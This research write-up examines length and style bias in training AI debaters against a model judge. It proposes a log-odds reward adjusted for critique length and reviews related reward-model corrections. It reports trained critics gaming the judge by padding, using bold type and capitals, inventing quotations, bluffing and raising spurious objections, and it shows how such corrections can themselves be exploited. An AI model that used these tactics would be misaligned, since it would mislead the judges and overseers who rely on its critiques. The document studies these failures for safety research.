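The word limit may also have kept Bob from explaining subtle errors. In one published example, 100 words were enough. Alice's answer required a cubic equation to have three positive roots, and Bob objected that at her chosen value it had only one. A flaw spread over several steps might take more words to explain.

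When given 150 words, Bob became more aggressive, using bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the game, though Alice's accuracy remained stable. The judge already had instructions to ignore persuasive language. Kenton and colleagues report that Bob also wrote in capitals and demanded that the judge reject a solution because of its "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

The debater did this even when prompted to be honest and to confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did later, because conceding earned no reward.

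### From votes to an adjusted reward

An adjusted reward would let Bob write as much as he liked and take away the votes that he won by length. It could work as follows:

1. Convert the votes into log-odds.
2. Subtract the style coefficient times the style difference.
3. Convert the result back into a number between 0 and 1.

If Bob gets b votes and Alice gets a:

Bob's reward = logistic(ln[b ÷ a] − c × d)

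Here c is the estimated style coefficient and d is the style difference. When two debaters write the same kind of speech, d is the difference in their lengths. A solution and a critique are different kinds of text, so it makes more sense to compare the critique's length with a reference length, such as 100 words.

Suppose Bob writes 180 words and gets five of the eight votes. His log-odds are ln(5 ÷ 3), or 0.51. If c is 1.0 per 100 words, the correction is 0.8, which leaves −0.29. His reward falls from 0.625 to 0.43, and Alice's rises from 0.375 to 0.57.

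The two rewards still sum to one, for the same reason that AlpacaEval's win rates are symmetric. Alice's unadjusted log-odds are ln(a ÷ b) and her style difference is −d, so her adjusted log-odds are the negative of Bob's.

A penalty for long critiques that applies only to Bob discourages him from padding, but Alice still loses the votes that his padding won. The adjusted reward returns those votes to her, so a correct solution earns more even when Bob's critique is long.

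A developer could skip the last step, converting back to a probability, and train on the log-odds directly. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) compared both kinds of reward without a style correction. Debaters trained on the log-odds of the judge's confidence won 42% of debates against those trained on the confidence itself. On the log-odds scale, raising the judge's confidence from 90% to 99% increases the reward more than raising it from 50% to 90%, which may encourage debaters to chase wins that are already nearly certain.

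### Unanimous votes

If all eight votes go to one side, the log-odds are still infinite, and no correction can change that. Adding half a vote to each side fixes this. Eight votes to none become 8.5 to 0.5, which gives log-odds of 2.83 and a reward of 0.94. The rewards still sum to one because both sides get the same addition.

The size of the addition is arbitrary, though, and can change which debater gets the higher reward. Suppose the correction for Bob's length is 2.5 and he wins all eight votes. His adjusted reward is 0.58 if half a vote is added to each side, but 0.42 if a whole vote is added.

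Eight votes also cannot show how large a lead is. Suppose Bob leads by 1.0 on substance and by another 6.0 from length. He will almost certainly win all eight votes. A correct adjustment would leave a lead of 1.0 and a reward of 0.73. But the smoothed votes show a lead of only 2.83, so subtracting 6.0 leaves −3.17 and a reward of 0.04. Many verdicts may have been like this in the runs where Bob won almost every time.

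Bob can exploit the same flaw by writing very little. Suppose c is 2.0 per 100 words, which matches the judge's true bias. Alice's solution is clearly correct, so Bob gets no votes whatever he writes. If he writes 100 words, his smoothed reward is 0.06. If he writes five words, the correction adds 1.9 to his log-odds for brevity, and his reward rises to 0.28. Alice's reward falls from 0.94 to 0.72, although she did nothing wrong. This resembles the truncation attack on AlpacaEval, but it works even when the coefficient is right.

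A judge that reports probabilities would reduce both problems, because it can distinguish 95% from 99.9%. Arnesen and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo was overconfident when they asked it to state a probability. They then fine-tuned it on human verdicts and used the probability it assigned to each debater's name as the next word. These probabilities were much better calibrated. A developer would still have to check calibration near 0 and 1, where a small error in probability is a large error in log-odds.

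### A coefficient that is too small or too large

Suppose the judge adds 3.0 to Bob's log-odds for every 100 words, and Bob and Alice are level on substance when he writes 100 words. The table shows Bob's reward for different critique lengths, assuming that the judge's probabilities are known exactly and that the extra words contain no evidence:

| Coefficient subtracted | 50 words | 100 words | 150 words | 200 words |
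|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 3 (correct) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.27 |

With an estimate of 2, Bob still gains by padding, only more slowly. With an estimate of 4, he gains by cutting words, even if they were useful. For example, suppose he has a piece of evidence that takes 40 words and adds 0.3 to his log-odds on substance. Including it changes his adjusted log-odds by:

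0.3 + (3 − 4) × 0.4 = −0.1

Bob therefore does better without the evidence. If the estimate is 2, the same evidence earns him 0.7. But 40 words of padding would earn him 0.4, so part of his reward still has nothing to do with the evidence.

The estimated effect of length could realistically be too large if long critiques in the original data tended to contain better objections. Training on the corrected reward would then teach Bob to leave out those better objections.

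A small error in the adjustment is also more serious in training than on a leaderboard. Suppose that a length bias of 0.2 log-odds per 100 words remains in the judge's adjusted verdicts. An extra 50 words would raise a critique's even chance of winning to only 52%, but an extra 1,000 would raise it to 88%. On a leaderboard, the error depends on how much the models happen to write, but in training Bob can keep writing more for as long as it helps him win. A word limit would cap this advantage, so combining it with style adjustment may work better than using either alone.

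*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) finds, in a theoretical analysis, that slight errors in the model or noise in the verifier's feedback can cause a disproportionate loss of accuracy when a system learns through debate. The paper does not analyse style coefficients, but a wrong coefficient would introduce error into the feedback, so the finding is a reason for caution about using style-adjusted verdicts as a reward.

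### Length corrections in reward models

The most closely related experiments are on reward models, which give each answer a score that predicts human preferences. Developers train a chatbot to raise its score. If people prefer long answers, or the reward model scores them higher, the chatbot learns to write more.

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) separates length from quality inside the reward model. The reward model gives each answer two scores, and their sum is trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. A second objective pushes one score to correlate with length and the other not to. The chatbot is then trained only on the score pushed away from length.

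This reduced the rank correlation between score and length from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy at predicting human preferences fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. But the accuracy figures for the two kinds of pairs show that much of the preference for length remained:

| Reward model | People preferred the longer answer | People preferred the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

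People preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. Based on these figures, the ordinary model picked the longer answer in about 78% of pairs and ODIN in about 73%. ODIN still picked longer answers more often than people did, even though its score hardly correlated with length.

This is probably because the correlation covers answers to many different prompts, while each pair contains two answers to the same prompt. A score can be unrelated to length across prompts and still be higher for the longer answer to each prompt. Developers of an adjusted debate reward should therefore test it on critiques of the same solution as well as on the whole collection.

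Chen and colleagues also tried subtracting a fixed amount per word from the reward, which is closer to the adjustment proposed here. This improved the balance between answer quality and length, but less than ODIN did. When eight students compared chatbots with similar average lengths, they preferred those trained with ODIN. The chatbots were small models from 2023, so the gain may differ for current ones.

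*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) leaves the reward model unchanged and corrects its scores. For each answer, the method fits a regression of score on length to the answers closest in length, weighting closer ones more heavily. It then repeats the fit with less weight on outliers. The resulting curve gives the typical score at each length.

Suppose answers of about 200 words typically score 1.0 and answers of about 400 words typically score 1.6. If the analyst subtracts the typical score for each length, a 200-word answer that scored 1.5 has 0.5 left and a 400-word answer that scored 1.8 has 0.2 left, so the shorter answer ranks higher. Unlike a single length coefficient, a curve of typical score against length can level off or turn downward where extra words stop helping.

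The curve needs no trusted labels, so a developer could refit it for each batch of debates. But subtracting the whole curve assumes that long and short texts are equally good on average, as the wide prior in the identification proof does. If the longer critiques in a batch are better, Bob loses credit for the difference.

Developers can also build a length adjustment into the training objective, as RainbowPO does.

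### Why coefficients go stale

The estimated coefficient describes the critiques Bob was writing when the analyst collected the data, but training then changes his critiques. Chen and colleagues point out that the relation between reward and length can change constantly during training because the distribution of answers shifts. They therefore tuned the penalty by hand instead of trying to calculate the right value.

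This could happen in debate in two ways. The first is that the content of the extra words changes. Suppose that early in training, 100 extra words add 1.0 to Bob's log-odds because the judge favours length, and another 0.5 because they usually contain a real objection. The regression gives a coefficient of 1.5 per 100 words. Once Bob has learned to pad, 100 extra words add only 1.0, but the correction still subtracts 1.5, so he loses 0.5 for each 100 words. He may respond by writing less and raising fewer real objections.

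The second is that the judge may respond differently to the new texts, even without retraining. In Kenton and colleagues' baseline, the judge's evaluations became shorter and more superficial as Alice's solutions changed. A judge that checks less of the mathematics may give more weight to appearance, and a coefficient estimated at the start of training would then be too small.

The analyst can re-estimate the coefficient periodically. Kenton and colleagues tested how fast the debaters changed by playing each one against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. Bob improved during roughly the first quarter of training and Alice during the first 40%. Neither made consistent progress after that. Re-estimating would probably matter most in this early period, though debaters can change their style without winning more often.

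Their training procedure also provides useful data for this, because it often samples several critiques of the same solution and has the judge vote on each. An analyst can give every solution its own term in the regression and compare only the critiques of that solution. Whether Alice is right does not vary among those critiques, so it cannot distort the length coefficient. Critique quality can still distort it, because the longest critique may be the one that identifies the error.

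The length coefficient becomes harder to re-estimate as training succeeds. If Bob settles on critiques whose lengths have a standard deviation of only three words, even 10,000 verdicts split fairly evenly give a margin of error of about 1.3 per 100 words. An organiser could keep some variation in length by assigning random word budgets in a small share of debates, or by having a separate model rewrite some critiques at a different length. The second method is safer if the rewrites keep the same objections.

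### Pressure on features outside the regression

Even an accurate and current length coefficient removes only the reward for length. If the judge also likes bold type, Bob has more reason to use it once extra length no longer helps him. Under the word limit at Google DeepMind, Bob could no longer gain by writing more, and he used bold type and capitals. This may be an example of the same pressure, but the paper does not compare debates with and without a limit, so he might have used them anyway.

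A length correction can even increase the reward for another feature. Suppose the judge adds 1.0 per 100 words and 0.3 for each bold phrase, and early critiques contain one more bold phrase for every 100 extra words. A regression on length alone gives a coefficient of 1.3. Bob then learns to write critiques that are 50 words shorter than the reference but contain four more bold phrases. The true effect of his style is:

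−0.5 + 4 × 0.3 = +0.7

The correction treats the critique as short and adds 0.65 to his log-odds, bringing his total advantage from style to 1.35. If the two sides are equal on substance, his reward is 0.67 without the correction and 0.79 with it.

The analyst can add a term for bold phrases, then one for capitals and one for words such as "catastrophic", but someone has to notice each new habit first. For example, the model became more overconfident under the length penalty that Lamparth and colleagues tested.

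Some tactics are not matters of style. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by removing its reasoning step and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob then relied mainly on bluffs, often inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the problem. A program can detect invented quotations by comparing them with the solution, as the quote checkers in the reading debates did, but a style coefficient cannot be used to detect them.

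When Alice could reply, this weakened judge's verdicts stayed more accurate, and Alice's accuracy nearly matched that of debate with the ordinary judge. But Alice also began to use bold type, capitals and accusations. If both sides use them, some of the tactics' effects may cancel out, but an adjusted reward would need separate coefficients for critiques and rebuttals.

Such tactics may also be easier to learn than mathematics. Kenton and colleagues found that rewards from a model judge carried over to new problems better than rewards based on correct answers. They suggest that exploiting a weakness in the judge may work on every problem, whereas a mathematical skill helps with only some. Bold type would fit this explanation because Bob can use it without understanding the solution.

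### How trained debaters changed their arguments

Training can also make debaters use more evidence. Arnesen and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to debate questions about stories that the judge could not read. Both debaters wrote two speeches, and each was rewarded according to the judge's average confidence in its side at the end. The trained debater won 82.5% of its debates against the version from before this training. Judge accuracy in debates between two copies of the same model rose by 4 percentage points.

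The trained debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words. For comparison, Arnesen and colleagues also trained consultants, who try to persuade the judge without an opponent. The consultants' speeches contained 70% fewer quoted words, though this change was barely significant, and judge accuracy did not improve. In the final consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material repeated material from the first speech.

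Arnesen and colleagues do not say whether the debaters' speeches also became longer. If debaters added quotations without cutting anything else, an adjustment for total length could have discouraged quoting. Suppose a debater adds 60 words of quotation, which raise her log-odds of winning by 0.5, and the judge has no bias toward length. If the regression wrongly estimates a length effect of 1.0 per 100 words, the adjustment subtracts 0.6, so quoting lowers her adjusted log-odds by 0.1. Counting only the debater's own words and repeated quotations would avoid this penalty, but she could then fill her speech with new, irrelevant quotations.

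They also tested whether the debaters had just learned the quirks of one judge. Across the versions saved during training, the debaters' win rates with the original judge and with an untrained GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants. The debaters' methods therefore worked on both judges, but padding would too if both judges liked long speeches.

The results give little reason to think that opponents will expose padding. Judges were as accurate after one speech from each side, when nobody could reply, as they were after two. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that refutation did not yet seem to influence the verdicts, and that having an opponent helped mainly because the judge could weigh both sides' evidence.

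Kenton and colleagues also describe concurrent work in which a smaller open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, played a similar game of solution and critique. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. A developer who tracked only the solver's accuracy would have missed this. The model could solve most of the problems at the start, which may explain why its solutions kept improving despite the unreliable verdicts.

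### An experiment that nobody here has run

None of these studies trained debaters on regression-adjusted verdicts. Kenton and colleagues used the raw share of votes and set a word limit, and Arnesen and colleagues used the judge's raw confidence. The work on reward models adjusted the scores of single answers, to which no opponent replies.

Before adding a critic, a developer could test the adjusted reward in a setup that produced a negative result at Google DeepMind. Kenton and colleagues showed the judge two of Alice's solutions to the same problem and rewarded the one it preferred. They hoped that a direct comparison would be harder to exploit, but Alice exploited it faster than she exploited the ordinary baseline, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. The setup suits a first test because both texts are solutions, so the difference in their lengths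 is easy to interpret.

A test in debate could use the same models and problems under four conditions: a raw reward, a raw reward with a limit of 100 words, an adjusted reward, and an adjusted reward with the limit. The last two would need a judge that reports calibrated probabilities and a coefficient that the analyst re-estimates during training. The following proposal lists what to measure at regular intervals:

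- Alice's accuracy on problems with known answers.
- The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones, which is how Kenton and colleagues detect reward hacking. It is 1 for a judge that is always right and about 0 for one that guesses.
- The length of the critiques, and the share that identify a real error.
- Several features outside the regression, such as bold phrases, capitals and invented quotations.

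The adjusted reward would be better than the word limit if the judge stayed as accurate and Bob used the extra space to explain real errors. If critiques became very short, that would probably mean the coefficient was too large. If the judge became less accurate while length stayed stable, the researchers should look for a tactic that the regression does not measure.
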